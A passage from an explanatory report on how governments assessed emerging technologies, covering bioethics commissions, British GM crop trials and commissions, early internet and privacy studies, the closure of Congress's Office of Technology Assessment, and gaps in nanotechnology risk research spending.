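This office would recognise problems early, which the committee considered more practical than trying to anticipate the effects of unknown discoveries. The members saw little sense in imagining dilemmas when the country already had so many. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but early recognition only helps if somebody responds. The government had recognised the problem with IVF early enough to require a review in its regulations, but then closed the body that was supposed to carry it out.

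The committee also weakened its proposal by listing embryo research among the subjects for a national commission while warning that issues involving abortion were not yet ready for useful public deliberation. A commission that followed this warning would have had trouble with the research that had gone without review since the Ethics Advisory Board closed.

Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each created a bioethics commission. In *Free the National Bioethics Commission* (2003), the bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained that the first two lacked independence and firm bipartisan support. He wrote that the cloning of Dolly the sheep overwhelmed the Clinton commission's agenda, and that Bush settled his policies on cloning and stem cells without waiting for his commission's advice. Brian and Cook-Deegan are more positive. They value the public debate that the Bush and Obama commissions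 encouraged, even when it did not change policy.

### Britain looks for the gaps

The British government began its review in December 1998, during a public dispute over genetically modified (GM) food. Jack Cunningham, the minister responsible, listed the review's questions in Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. The first two were what gaps existed in the work of the expert committees on biotechnology and whether their overlaps were justified. Others concerned ethics, public confidence and whether the system could keep up with the technology.

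Evidence from the Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, described one large gap. Committees reviewed each proposed GM crop separately, and no body was responsible for studying the combined effects of many such crops or how they might change farming. For example, a farmer who grows a crop that tolerates a weedkiller will probably use that weedkiller differently, so the effect on wildlife depends on both products. The Royal Society's *Regulation of Biotechnology in the UK* (1999) asked the government to consider the applications for the crop and the weedkiller together and to monitor the long-term effects on farming. The gap was already known, since a panel of members of the public had asked for some form of overall monitoring in 1994.

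The system also duplicated work. A company that wanted to sell one GM plant as both human food and animal feed might have to apply under two European laws, which different British ministries handled. The ministries might each consult the other's advisers.

The Royal Society recommended extending the remits of existing committees to cover most of the missing subjects. It also wanted the specialist committees to report to an overarching body, and suggested putting their chairs on it. But it warned that many concerns could not be resolved without long-term field trials and laboratory work. Broader remits would not have paid for more work. In *Statement on Biotechnology* (1999), the MP Lynne Jones reported that the outgoing chairman of the committee on releases to the environment had called it seriously under-resourced.

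The review ended in May 1999. Philip Webb, who joined one of the resulting commissions, writes in *The UK Human Genetics Commission* (2001) that the review found the arrangements "too fragmented (particularly on the health side)". He adds that they were hard to understand and too inflexible. Cunningham told Parliament that the government would keep reviewing products case by case and add two commissions to take a longer view (Hansard, 1999). The Human Genetics Commission would cover people and health care, and the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission would cover farming and the environment. A new Food Standards Agency took on GM food. Britain had therefore replaced a division among many committees with a broader division by subject, though the specialist committees continued underneath it.

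### The farm-scale trials

By then the government had launched its farm-scale evaluations, field trials to find out whether some GM crops would harm wildlife. They addressed part of the gap that the Royal Society had described, because they tested each crop together with the weedkiller it tolerated. UK Parliament's *GM Farm Trials*, a September 2000 briefing by its science office, describes how researchers split each field in two. The farmer grew a weedkiller-tolerant GM crop in one half and the ordinary version, managed in the usual way, in the other. Researchers compared the weeds, the seeds in the soil, and animals such as snails, beetles and butterflies.

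In 2000 the trials covered 73 sites planted with beet, maize and oilseed rape. Three publicly funded research centres ran them, and a scientific committee oversaw the methods, but the researchers chose the farms from a list that an industry group had drawn up. Greenpeace campaigned against the trials and destroyed some of the crops.

Other critics objected to the design. Each comparison covered one growing season, but farmers usually rotate their crops over about four years and might in future grow tolerant varieties in several of those years. A small loss of weeds and insects in one season could become a large one over the rotation. The agriculture ministry was studying this separately. The campaign group GeneWatch complained that the researchers were not monitoring earthworms or soil microbes. The researchers replied that they could not measure every species and had made a reasonable compromise.

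The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission started work in 2000, after the GM crop trials had begun. Malcolm Grant, a professor of land economy, chaired it, and its members ranged from opponents of GM crops to employees of biotechnology companies. In its first report, *Crops on trial* (2001), the commission told ministers that the wildlife results, which they had intended to use to decide whether to allow commercial planting, would not be an adequate basis for allowing it. The Independent's *Advisers warn GM trials are inadequate* reports that the commission also wanted ministers to consider ethics, consult the public more and reconsider the distances between GM and organic crops.

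Distance mattered because pollen can travel far beyond the edge of a field. In 1999 and 2000 about 400 British farmers sowed supposedly ordinary oilseed rape in which roughly 1 per cent of the seed was GM. The likely cause was cross-pollination in Canada, where the grower had kept the seed crop at least 4 kilometres from GM crops. The wildlife comparison was not designed to assess how such mixing would affect an organic farmer's business. The commission widened the assessment by raising such questions, and the government did hold a public debate on GM crops in 2003.

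The trial results came out that October. Walgate's *Mixed results in GM crop trial* reports that GM beet and oilseed rape reduced the variety of wildlife compared with ordinary crops, while GM maize increased it. But farmers had treated the ordinary maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union was banning, so the trial compared GM maize with a method they would soon have to abandon. In March 2004 the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and asked for new trials before any commercial planting, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004).

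Four days later the government approved the maize in principle. FWi's *Committee slams GM decision* reports that the MPs concluded ministers had not considered their objections in any depth. Nobody planted the maize commercially, because Bayer, which owned it, withdrew it at the end of the month. The trials had closed a gap in research for the crops they covered, though less convincingly for maize. The hand-over to ministers was weaker, because they could approve a crop without answering the committee's criticism of the evidence.

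### How the two British commissions ended

In December 2004 an independent reviewer recommended closing the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission. The Guardian reported that the government wanted to abolish it for repeatedly obstructing GM crops. Elliot Morley, a junior environment minister, denied this in a letter, according to FWi's *GM commission to be abolished*. He said the commission had finished its work programme and the reviewer had recommended a similar body with a wider remit.

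The commission closed at the end of April 2005 and named no successor on its website. Its closure reopened the gap it had filled. Committees still assessed individual products, but the body responsible for taking a broad view of GM farming was gone.

The Human Genetics Commission lasted longer and replaced three earlier advisory groups, which reduced fragmentation on the health side. In 2002 it recommended making it a crime to test someone's DNA without consent, with exceptions for forensic work, and Parliament created such an offence in the Human Tissue Act 2004. The commission also spent years examining the police DNA database, which would have been an awkward subject for an ordinary medical committee because it involved people's genetic information but not their health care.

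However, the Human Genetics Commission could not make other bodies follow its advice. The US President's Council on Bioethics' *Staff Background Paper On the British Regulatory System* (2002) notes that the commission had no power over the other genetics bodies and that none of them reported to it. The commission could identify gaps and share information. The Royal Society had proposed that specialist committees report to the body above them.

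Brian Salter and Mavis Jones studied the new arrangements between 2001 and 2003, using 53 interviews in Britain. They found that the commission was relatively open to outside groups, while the government departments that made policy remained closed and poorly coordinated. The government had merged its advisers on genetics but not the departments they advised. Their paper *Reforming the Governance of Human Genetics* recommended giving one administrative unit the power to coordinate the departments and link them to their advisers.

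The commission ended in 2012, after a government review of public bodies. Its replacement, the Emerging Science and Bioethics Advisory Committee, also covered developments in bioscience beyond genetics. BioNews' *Human Genetics Commission publish final report* says the outgoing members asked the new committee to establish schemes against genetic discrimination and to help find a long-term policy on genetic tests and insurance. The old commission had worked on both problems for a decade without fully resolving them.

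The broader committee soon struggled to find a role. At a meeting in September 2013, members complained that they had received little feedback from the Department of Health, and the chair noted that they had generated most of their work themselves. The department later decided not to renew their appointments. BioNews' *Future of the UK's bioscience advisory body in doubt* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the department wanted "a more flexible approach" than a standing committee allowed. The committee's remit was wide enough to cover most new questions in the field, but the department had shown little interest in seeking its advice.

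### IVF under a narrow regulator

Britain gave IVF its own regulator instead of leaving it to a broad commission. In 1984 the Warnock Committee, a temporary inquiry, recommended a regulator for IVF and embryo research, and Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority in 1990. More than half of its 21 members had to come from outside medicine and embryology. It licensed and inspected clinics, including private ones, and could close them by revoking their licences. Laboratories also needed its permission to work on human embryos. By the summer of 2001 it had received 135 applications for research licences and granted 115.

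The authority had a much narrower remit than the President's Commission, but it could refuse a licence, and its legal status made it harder to close than an advisory board. In the United States, the health department's rules controlled only federal funding, so even the Ethics Advisory Board could not have supervised private clinics in this way.

A remit set in law can also fall behind the science. Opponents of cloning went to court over whether the 1990 Act covered embryos made by cloning, a technique nobody had used in people when Parliament wrote the Act. In 2001, Parliament specifically banned cloning children. The following year, a House of Commons committee urged the government to prepare new legislation in case the opponents won, as Moore reports in *Human genetic research framework needs overhaul*.

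## Who assessed the internet before it spread, and what did they miss?

Governments began to assess networked computers in the early 1970s, about twenty years before most people had heard of the internet, but different bodies studied different parts. Privacy commissions studied databanks, American research committees studied security and network design, and European advisers studied the prospects for industry. Some of this work was remarkably accurate. In the United States, only the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a remit broad enough to combine their findings, and it closed in September 1995, just as the public was starting to go online.

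### Databanks in the 1970s

In 1972 the American health secretary, Elliot Richardson, appointed the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems to study computerised records about people. He asked what harm these records might do, which safeguards might prevent it, how victims could get redress, and how the government should use Social Security numbers. The committee published its answers in 1973 in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee's members included computer specialists, managers, two state legislators and a union official. Most probably felt no urgency at first, but they grew more worried as they heard from more than 100 witnesses.

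One of their examples was the National Driver Register, which let each state check whether another state had withdrawn an applicant's driving licence. Computer searches were so cheap that most states checked every applicant instead of only suspicious ones. The searches produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which staff narrowed to about 500. Roughly a quarter of those were still wrong, so about 125 people a day might have to prove that they had not lost their licences. The register could do little about mistakes in the data because it had no authority over the states that supplied the data.

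The committee proposed five principles:

- No system of personal records should be secret.
- People should be able to find out what a record contains and how an organisation uses it.
- Organisations should need consent to use information for a new purpose.
- People should be able to correct their records.
- Record keepers should make sure that data are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

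It recommended that Congress apply these to every automated system of personal data, with criminal penalties for violations. The IT Law Wiki traces both the Privacy Act of 1974 and the OECD's privacy guidelines to this code. But the hand-over only partly worked, because the Privacy Act covered federal agencies and not most private companies, including the kind that would later collect the most data.

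Similar commissions reported in Canada, Britain and Sweden at about the same time. France divided the subject between a commission and two senior officials. The commission studied computing and civil liberties, and its 1975 report led to a data protection law in 1978. That same year the officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, gave President Giscard d'Estaing a report on the computerisation of society, which was mainly about the economy and national independence. They feared that IBM, then the dominant computer maker, would control the world's data networks, and they wanted the French state to build up its own. They were early to warn about the power a single company could have over networks, although IBM did not become that company.

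### Security and network design

In the early 1990s the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, published assessments of computer security and network design. A graduate student's self-copying program had disabled thousands of computers on the early internet in November 1988, and the council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), supported by the Pentagon's research agency, explained why computers were so poorly protected. Most buyers could not tell a secure system from an insecure one, so manufacturers had little reason to spend money on security. Careless owners also endangered everyone else on the network, and the report's committee compared them to factories polluting a crowded area.

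The committee thought the government had made matters worse by dividing the work badly. The National Security Agency knew most about the subject but concentrated on keeping secrets. It paid little attention to whether someone could tamper with data or disable a system, which mattered more to a bank or a hospital. The civilian standards agency was supposed to help everyone else but received very little money. The committee wrote that "internecine conflict" and underfunding had hamstrung the government's efforts.

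*Computers at Risk*, a 1991 National Research Council report, recommended that Congress charter a private, non-profit Information Security Foundation. The foundation would write basic security principles, test products against them, record incidents and pass information between commercial and military specialists. Congress never chartered it. The report also advised manufacturers to ship systems with the security features switched on. This advice went largely unheeded for thirty years, and in 2023 the American cybersecurity agency was still urging software companies to follow it.

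The National Science Foundation, which paid for the main American research network, commissioned the National Research Council to study how to keep serving researchers and teachers as the internet became a commercial service. *Realizing the Information Future* (1994), the Council's report, answered this question and also proposed a design for a national network. The internet had about 15 million users at the time.

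The design had four layers. The lowest carried bits over any kind of line, and the next organised them into a form programs could use. The third held shared functions such as billing and directories, and the top layer held the services people used, such as electronic mail. Separating the layers was meant to let a company offer a new service without owning any wires, and to stop the owner of the wires from keeping competitors out.

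OTA had started work on several of these subjects earlier. Its *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) concluded that federal agencies, by linking and comparing their files, were rapidly creating what amounted to a national database on most Americans. Congress passed a law on such comparisons two years later. *Critical Connections* (1990) considered how new communications would affect business, politics, culture and private life. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994) covered encryption, the protection of government data, and the law on privacy and electronic commerce.

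### Commissions on the information society

By the mid-1990s governments had started to treat networks as a matter of economic policy. In 1994 a group under Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for industry, advised European leaders to open telecommunications to competition and let private investment lead. Many of its members ran large companies. The group saw a danger that society would divide into people with access to the new networks and people without it, but its main worry was that Europe would fall behind. Two years later the House of Lords science committee published an agenda for Britain, which also dealt largely with how to create the information society.

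The German parliament set up a much broader inquiry, the Enquete commission on the future of the media, which worked from 1995 to 1998 and published separate reports on competition and diversity of opinion, copyright, consumer protection, data security, and the protection of children. No other early assessment came as close to the subjects people now associate with large platforms. The commission could not examine those platforms, since Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. It focused on harmful content when it considered child protection, and on broadcasters and publishers when it considered diversity of opinion.

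### What three of the reports foresaw

The three American committee reports had different remits, which explains much of what each of them missed.

| Subject | Records (1973) | Security (1991) | Networks (1994) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Main subject | A risk of weak security | Wanted protection built in |
| Security | Thought employees more dangerous than intruders | Main subject | Wanted protection built in |
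| Concentrated power | Organisations' power over individuals | Not a main concern | Feared closed networks |
| False information | Errors in personal records | Tampering with stored data | Not a main concern |
| Effects on children | Social Security numbers for pupils | Not a main concern | Schools' access to the network |

The predictions about privacy have proved the most accurate. In a foreword to the 1973 report, Caspar Weinberger, Richardson's successor, wrote that networked computers were "destined to become the principal medium for making, storing, and using records about people". The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems saw a growing imbalance, because such systems could influence someone's life far more readily than that person could influence them. The committee's third principle, on consent for new uses of personal data, closely fits the Cambridge Analytica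 scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy used data on tens of millions of Facebook users for election campaigns. A personality quiz had collected the data with Facebook's permission.

The committee's technical forecasts were less successful. It described a master file holding a dossier on nearly everyone as "currently remote", because the separate files were too different to merge easily. This was not exactly wrong about 1973, but thirteen years later OTA thought the government was close to having such a file. The committee also believed that good technical protection could stop all but the best-equipped intruders, and that most leaks came from employees who took bribes or did favours. Both beliefs were reasonable when few outsiders could reach a computer from a distance.

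By 1991 the security committee saw outside attack as a serious danger. Its members wrote that the country had been lucky so far, and that a future terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". They correctly predicted serious damage but were largely wrong about who would cause it. Malicious software disrupted British hospitals in 2017, and another attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline in 2021. Governments blamed North Korea for the first and criminals for the second.

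The 1994 committee worried about concentrated power but looked for it in the wrong layer of the network. It expected "considerable pressure to develop closed networks" from cable, telephone and entertainment companies, which might carry only their own services. It hoped its design would allow "fair and open competition among providers of all sorts at each of the layers". The internet's lower layers did stay fairly open, but a few companies came to dominate search, social networking and online shopping in the top layer. The openness helped them, because they could reach the whole world without a telephone company's permission.

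The committee did notice the data these businesses depend on. According to Elon University, which has collected early predictions about the internet, the committee wrote that "who owns and accesses what information" about people's use of the network needed further exploration, but it did not answer the question.

False information received less attention because people were mostly afraid of censorship. The National Research Council reprinted the principles of several campaign groups in an appendix to its 1994 report. One of them, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wanted networks to carry messages "regardless of the content", as telephone companies do. This would protect people from censorship by a network's owner, but it would do little about a company whose software chooses which messages to show to millions of people. Such software was not yet widely used.

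Narrow remits explain the failure to protect data held by private companies better than they explain the other omissions. The 1973 committee had identified that problem and proposed a remedy, which Congress adopted only in part. A single body covering the whole subject in 1994 might well have examined false information and children's wellbeing, but it would have had to imagine the advertising-funded social network first.

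### When ethics councils reached digital technology

Bioethics councils might have taken up the questions that the engineers left out, but they came to digital technology late, and usually through medicine. The European Commission set up an ethics advisory group for biotechnology in 1991. Its successor, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, has also covered other technologies since 1998. It issued opinions on computerised health care in 1999 and on electronic implants in the human body in 2005.

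The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies published its first general opinion on the ethics of information and communication technologies in February 2012, when Facebook had just reported 845 million monthly users. The subject had been within the group's remit for about fourteen years, so broadening the remit had not closed this gap in research. The group worked mostly on requests from the European Commission, whose president asked for this opinion in 2011.

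National councils followed a similar path. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported on the use of health and biological data in 2015, and the German Ethics Council reported on big data and health in 2017. In France, a pilot committee for digital ethics started work under the national ethics committee only in 2019. The doctors and philosophers on these councils had spent years on embryos and organ donation, so they noticed computers first in hospitals. They had less reason to examine online shops or discussion sites, even though these affected far more people.

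### How Congress closed its technology office

OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Republicans had won control of the House of Representatives for the first time in forty years and had promised to cut spending, including spending on Congress itself. OTA had about 140 permanent staff and, according to the Congressional Research Service, a budget of $21.3 million that year, less than one per cent of the budget for the legislative branch. The act that ended its funding became law in November, after the staff had left.

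The official reason was duplication. Representative Ron Packard, who was in charge of the spending bill, told the House that several agencies were "doing very much the same thing in terms of studies and reports". He named the Congressional Research Service and GAO, and suggested that the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors could do the rest. A Senate subcommittee chairman had made the same complaint in 1979. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the other agencies had different jobs, with GAO employing auditors and accountants and the Congressional Research Service busy answering members' requests.

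Packard's argument is weaker because Congress did not strengthen the agencies that were supposed to take over. GAO lost about a fifth of its staff between 1994 and 1996, and the Congressional Research Service lost about an eighth. A proposal to move OTA's work to the Research Service nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress opposed it. Congress briefly turned to the National Academies more often, then went back to its earlier habits.

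Graves and Schuman think that duplication was never the main motive for abolishing OTA. They argue that Republican leaders wanted a symbolic cut to Congress's own budget before making larger cuts elsewhere in government. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave the same reason for abolishing OTA, while telling a House committee that it did "good work and useful work". Some Republicans also resented OTA's criticism of President Reagan's missile defence plans and thought its staff leaned left. Other Republicans defended it, including Senators Ted Stevens and Chuck Grassley, while the Democrat Harry Reid called it a luxury.

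In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress had ever used it. This fits the earlier explanation well, because an office that mostly served committee leaders had few supporters among ordinary members, which made it an easy target when the leadership needed something to cut.

### Did the closure make Congress miss the internet's harms?

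People who want OTA back often connect its closure with later failures. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), a press release from Representative Don Beyer's office, the sponsors of the latest bill complain that Congress lost its expertise "as we entered the digital age". An earlier summary from the Office of Rep. Takano, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, links the closure to present problems with data privacy and artificial intelligence. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) accuses Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, of having "lobotomized" Congress's technical brain trust.

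OTA had staff who had followed computer networks for more than a decade, and Congress sometimes acted on its warnings, as it did after the 1986 privacy study. After OTA closed, Congress had no office of its own assessing technology for seven years, until GAO published its first technology assessment for Congress in November 2002. The web became part of ordinary life during those years.

However, the most important American law on platforms does not fit the story well. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and many critics blame it for the spread of false and harmful material. The House adopted the clause in August 1995, while OTA was still open. A typical OTA study took a year and a half, so the office could hardly have assessed a proposal introduced a few weeks earlier.

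According to the Congressional Research Service, a study by Richard Sclove for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found that OTA had also failed to identify social effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, or to explain how one technology can set off a chain of others. Social media depended on such a combination of cheap storage, targeted advertising and, later, camera phones. OTA had studied privacy, security, encryption and network access, and might have gone on to study platforms, but its past work gives no strong reason to think it would have recognised their harms early.

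Other bodies continued to assess the internet after 1995. In the late 1990s, a presidential commission warned about attacks on infrastructure through computer networks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace*, the commission distinguished local hackers from organised criminals and from hostile states or terrorists. In 1996 a small campaign group, the Center for Media Education, showed how websites collected personal information from children. Congress restricted the practice two years later for children under 13. Congress also asked for a study of young people and online pornography from the National Research Council, whose committee reported in 2002.

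These examples suggest that Congress could still learn about a harm when somebody described it clearly and legislators were willing to act. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019) argues that Congress had plenty of information but had lost the ability to use it. The House held about 6,000 hearings a year in the 1970s but only 2,000 in 2014. Committee staff had fallen by 35 per cent since 1985, and party leaders often bypassed the committees on important bills. If Tudor and Warner are right, another OTA report in 2005 might have gone unread with the others. But the loss of OTA was part of the same decline, so their evidence does not show that closing it was harmless.

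Europe offers a rough comparison, because Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands all kept their parliamentary technology offices. The European Parliament's office had one clear success, a 1998 study of surveillance technology that drew attention to Echelon, a system the United States and its allies used to intercept communications. The Parliament then held a long inquiry, which ended in 2001. Such an office can evidently bring a neglected hazard to legislators' attention.

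The offices did not stop the same few American platforms from dominating European markets, and European governments were also slow to respond. Germany passed a law on illegal content on social networks in 2017, and the European Union adopted its main law on platforms in 2022. Europeans have much stronger privacy law than Americans, but it mostly began before the offices existed. Sweden passed its data law in 1973 and France in 1978, and the French parliamentary office dates from 1983 and the German one from 1990. European privacy law is probably stronger because legislators applied the principles of the 1970s to companies as well as governments.

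### Attempts to revive or replace the office

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it, but it has built up GAO instead. In 2001 it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, which became the 2002 report on fingerprint and face recognition at the border. GAO had produced 16 assessments by 2019, when it created a dedicated science and technology team with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140.

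Tudor and Warner thought this was too small a change. In 2018, only 14 of GAO's 633 reports were explicitly about science and technology, and GAO usually examined how existing programmes had performed. They proposed a new office that would work closely with staff and give quick technical advice on draft laws. They did not want to restore OTA in its old form, because its reports took too long and it had served a narrow group of members. By October 2026, however, Tudor had written *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, which argued for bringing OTA back.

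In 2019 the House voted $6 million for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but the final budget left the money out. The sum was less than a fifth of the office's 1995 budget, adjusted for inflation. Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill's Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group* describes a bill from the same period that would have renamed OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

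The draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make GAO's technology team permanent in law, so that it no longer depended on yearly instructions from spending committees. The draft *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a congressional science and technology adviser with a five-year term, to serve as a central contact for members and their staff. A review that Congress commissioned in 2018 made a similar recommendation.

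Representative Mark Takano and four colleagues from both parties introduced the latest bill to restore the office itself in late October 2026. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the new office would have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. It would also report on important trends in science and technology and have to answer members' questions within two weeks. The deadline addresses the old complaint about slow reports and would probably attract more users. It could also fill the staff's time with questions members already know to ask, leaving less for hazards nobody has raised. The sponsors had about two months to pass the bill before the session ended, and they specified no funding.

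## Why did nanotechnology have gaps in risk research when so many bodies studied it?

Nanotechnology means making and using materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. Familiar substances can behave differently at this size. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports that copper turns transparent and that gold, which normally reacts with almost nothing, drives chemical reactions. Manufacturers want these properties, but the same changes mean that safety data on the ordinary material may not apply.

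In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008) explained the problem to Congress by comparing a knife with a frying pan. Both are mostly iron, but their shapes make them dangerous in visibly different ways. Nanoparticles are too small for people to see their shape, so a jar of nanoscale titanium dioxide looks like any other white powder.

People asked for research on nanotechnology's hazards before most of the products were on sale, and governments paid for it. The National Research Council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012) suggests that experts had analysed nanotechnology's possible consequences in advance more thoroughly than those of any other emerging technology. Important questions still went unstudied, so a lack of early attention cannot fully explain the gaps.

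### Who assessed nanotechnology

The largest effort was the US National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which President Clinton announced in January 2000. It began coordinating the research of many federal agencies the following year. Congress gave the programme a legal basis in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. The Act focused mainly on American leadership and turning research into products, but it also called for research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns. A working group of research and regulatory agencies began meeting informally in 2003 to coordinate research on risks to health and the environment.

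Many other bodies took part:

- The ETC Group, a campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research in 2003. The insurer Swiss Re published its own worries a year later.
- Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report in 2004 that other countries also used. It concluded that the lack of evidence about manufactured nanoparticles was causing considerable uncertainty, and it recommended research and precautions.
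- The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies started in 2005 at the Wilson Center in Washington, with money from the Pew Charitable Trusts. It kept public lists of consumer products and of risk research.
- Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, asked for at least $100 million a year of federal risk research. In 2007 it published a method for managing the risks with the chemical company DuPont.
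- The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing British advisory body, reported in 2008. It warned that existing regulation could not be relied on to catch problems before a new material was everywhere. The government closed the commission in 2011.
- The National Research Council reviewed the American government's research strategy in 2009 and proposed its own in 2012.

None of these bodies, including the NNI, could order another to study a particular hazard. The NNI had no research money of its own, and its "budget" was the sum of what the agencies had decided to spend.

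### How much did the government spend on risk?

The NNI first estimated that agencies spent about $100 million a year on risk-related research. Critics objected that much of this work had no obvious connection with safety. In 2005 the NNI published a stricter estimate of $38.5 million for fiscal year 2006, out of a requested nanotechnology budget of $1.06 billion. It did not list the projects, so outsiders could not check the figure.

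The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies then built an inventory from what individual agencies would disclose. Maynard (2006), in *Nanotechnology*, used it to calculate two spending totals for 2005. The broad total, $30.6 million, included any project with some relevance to risk, even if the scientists were developing a product or studying accidental particles such as welding fumes. The narrow total, $10.8 million, included only projects aimed specifically at the health and environmental risks of engineered nanomaterials.

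Most of the difference came from the National Science Foundation, which the NNI credited with $24 million of risk research. Maynard found only $2.5 million of the agency's work highly relevant. The two counts covered slightly different periods, and some agencies had withheld details, but he thought these problems were too small to explain the gap.

In April 2008, GAO checked the projects behind the government's figure for 2006 spending on nanotechnology risk research, which by then was $37.7 million. It examined 119 projects at the five agencies that did nearly all the work and found that 22 of them, worth about $7 million, were not mainly about risk. Many of the 22 explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect dangerous chemicals.

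Maynard reassessed a different official list. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research*, published that February, had described 246 projects from 2006 worth a total of $68 million. He rated 62 of them highly relevant and estimated their cost at $12.8 million.

| Count | Year | Total | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
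| NNI budget estimate | 2006 | $38.5m | Work that agencies reported as mainly about risk |
| Maynard, broad | 2005 | $30.6m | Anything with some relevance to risk |
| Maynard, narrow | 2005 | $10.8m | Work aimed at the risks of engineered nanomaterials |
| NNI strategy | 2006 | $68m | 246 projects, including instruments and medicine |
| Maynard's recount of that list | 2006 | $12.8m | The 62 projects he rated highly relevant |
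| Maynard, full inventory | 2006 | $20.4m | Highly relevant work, including projects the NNI had missed |
| GAO's check | 2006 | About $30m | The reported $37.7m less the 22 doubtful projects |

The contrast between $68 million and $13 million is the most dramatic, but it is a little unfair to the government. The National Academies' *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology* notes in a footnote that the list of 246 projects included work on measurement and medicine that the government had left out of its annual budget figure for risk research. Maynard agreed that the NNI was right to list these projects, but objected that it had added up their cost without saying how relevant each one was.

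His own ratings involved judgement too. One of the largest projects he rated highly relevant was a university programme on asthma, at nearly $950,000. He also had no funding figure for more than a dozen of the highly relevant projects, so his total may be too low.

GAO probably had better information about individual projects, since it could question the agencies about doubtful cases, while Maynard worked from published summaries. Judging by all these counts, the government probably spent between $20 million and $30 million on risk research in 2006, or about 2 per cent of the $1.3 billion it spent on nanotechnology that year. That share is well below the official figure and well above the 1 per cent that critics usually quoted.

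### How a programme can look covered on paper

GAO found no sign that agencies had deliberately inflated the numbers. Officials had to put each project into one of seven budget categories. None suited projects that used nanotechnology to clean up pollution, so officials chose the environmental category because it seemed closest. They had no guidance on dividing a project between categories, and the White House budget office checked only the total for each category. The count also missed relevant research. The National Institutes of Health was learning how nanoparticles interact with cells while developing new ways to deliver drugs, but this did not count as risk research because safety was not its main purpose.

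In its 2008 strategy, the NNI used its list of projects to look for gaps, so this accounting problem affected its planning too. The list included several cancer centres that, by Maynard's estimates, each received more than $3 million a year. Scientists there were designing particles to find or treat tumours, and might learn something about safety in the process. But listing such a centre under human health makes the subject look well covered even when nobody is studying whether the particles harm the workers who make them.

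The National Research Council's reviewers concluded in 2009 that this analysis overstated how much relevant research the government was funding. They praised the cooperation among 18 agencies, which they thought would prevent duplication, but wrote that the document "does not describe a strategy for nano-risk research". It lacked clear objectives, a way to measure progress and a cost estimate. In its reply, the government welcomed parts of the review and asked for factual corrections (National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review*, 2009). When the strategy appeared, Richard Denison of Environmental Defense had welcomed the first detailed list of projects but said that key elements of a full strategy were still missing (*NNI's new strategy*).

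### The hazards that researchers neglected

Maynard sorted the 2005 projects by the part of the body they studied and found 24 on the lungs, five on the skin, two on the heart and blood vessels, two on the central nervous system, and none on the gut. Companies were already selling food supplements and other products containing nanomaterials that were meant to be swallowed. He also found that most of the money for studying particular materials went to carbon, which was in about a third of the consumer products on his project's list. Silver was in almost as many products but received far less money.

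He wondered whether research emphasized lungs because someone had carefully compared the risks or just because lung specialists were more active in the field. Starting with lungs made sense, because scientists already knew that fine particles in polluted air cause disease. But nobody was responsible for noticing that specialists in other organs were missing.

The gut was a gap in research because several agencies shared responsibility for it. The Environmental Protection Agency funded a small study of swallowed nanoparticles and the colon, at about $100,000 a year. Six years after Maynard's report identified this gap, the National Research Council still found that scientists had made little progress on swallowed nanomaterials. It added that researchers kept studying simple materials such as metal oxides, although industry was moving on to more complex ones that can change their behaviour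 inside the body.

The federal working group could see such gaps but could not make agencies fill them, because each chose its own projects. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health spent its entire nanotechnology budget on risk, and the Environmental Protection Agency spent 82 per cent. The National Science Foundation spent only 6 per cent, but its budget was so much larger that it accounted for more than half of the reported risk research. It funds basic science, so its choices depended heavily on what university researchers wanted to study. The Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which would have to deal with an unsafe product, had no listed budget for this research.

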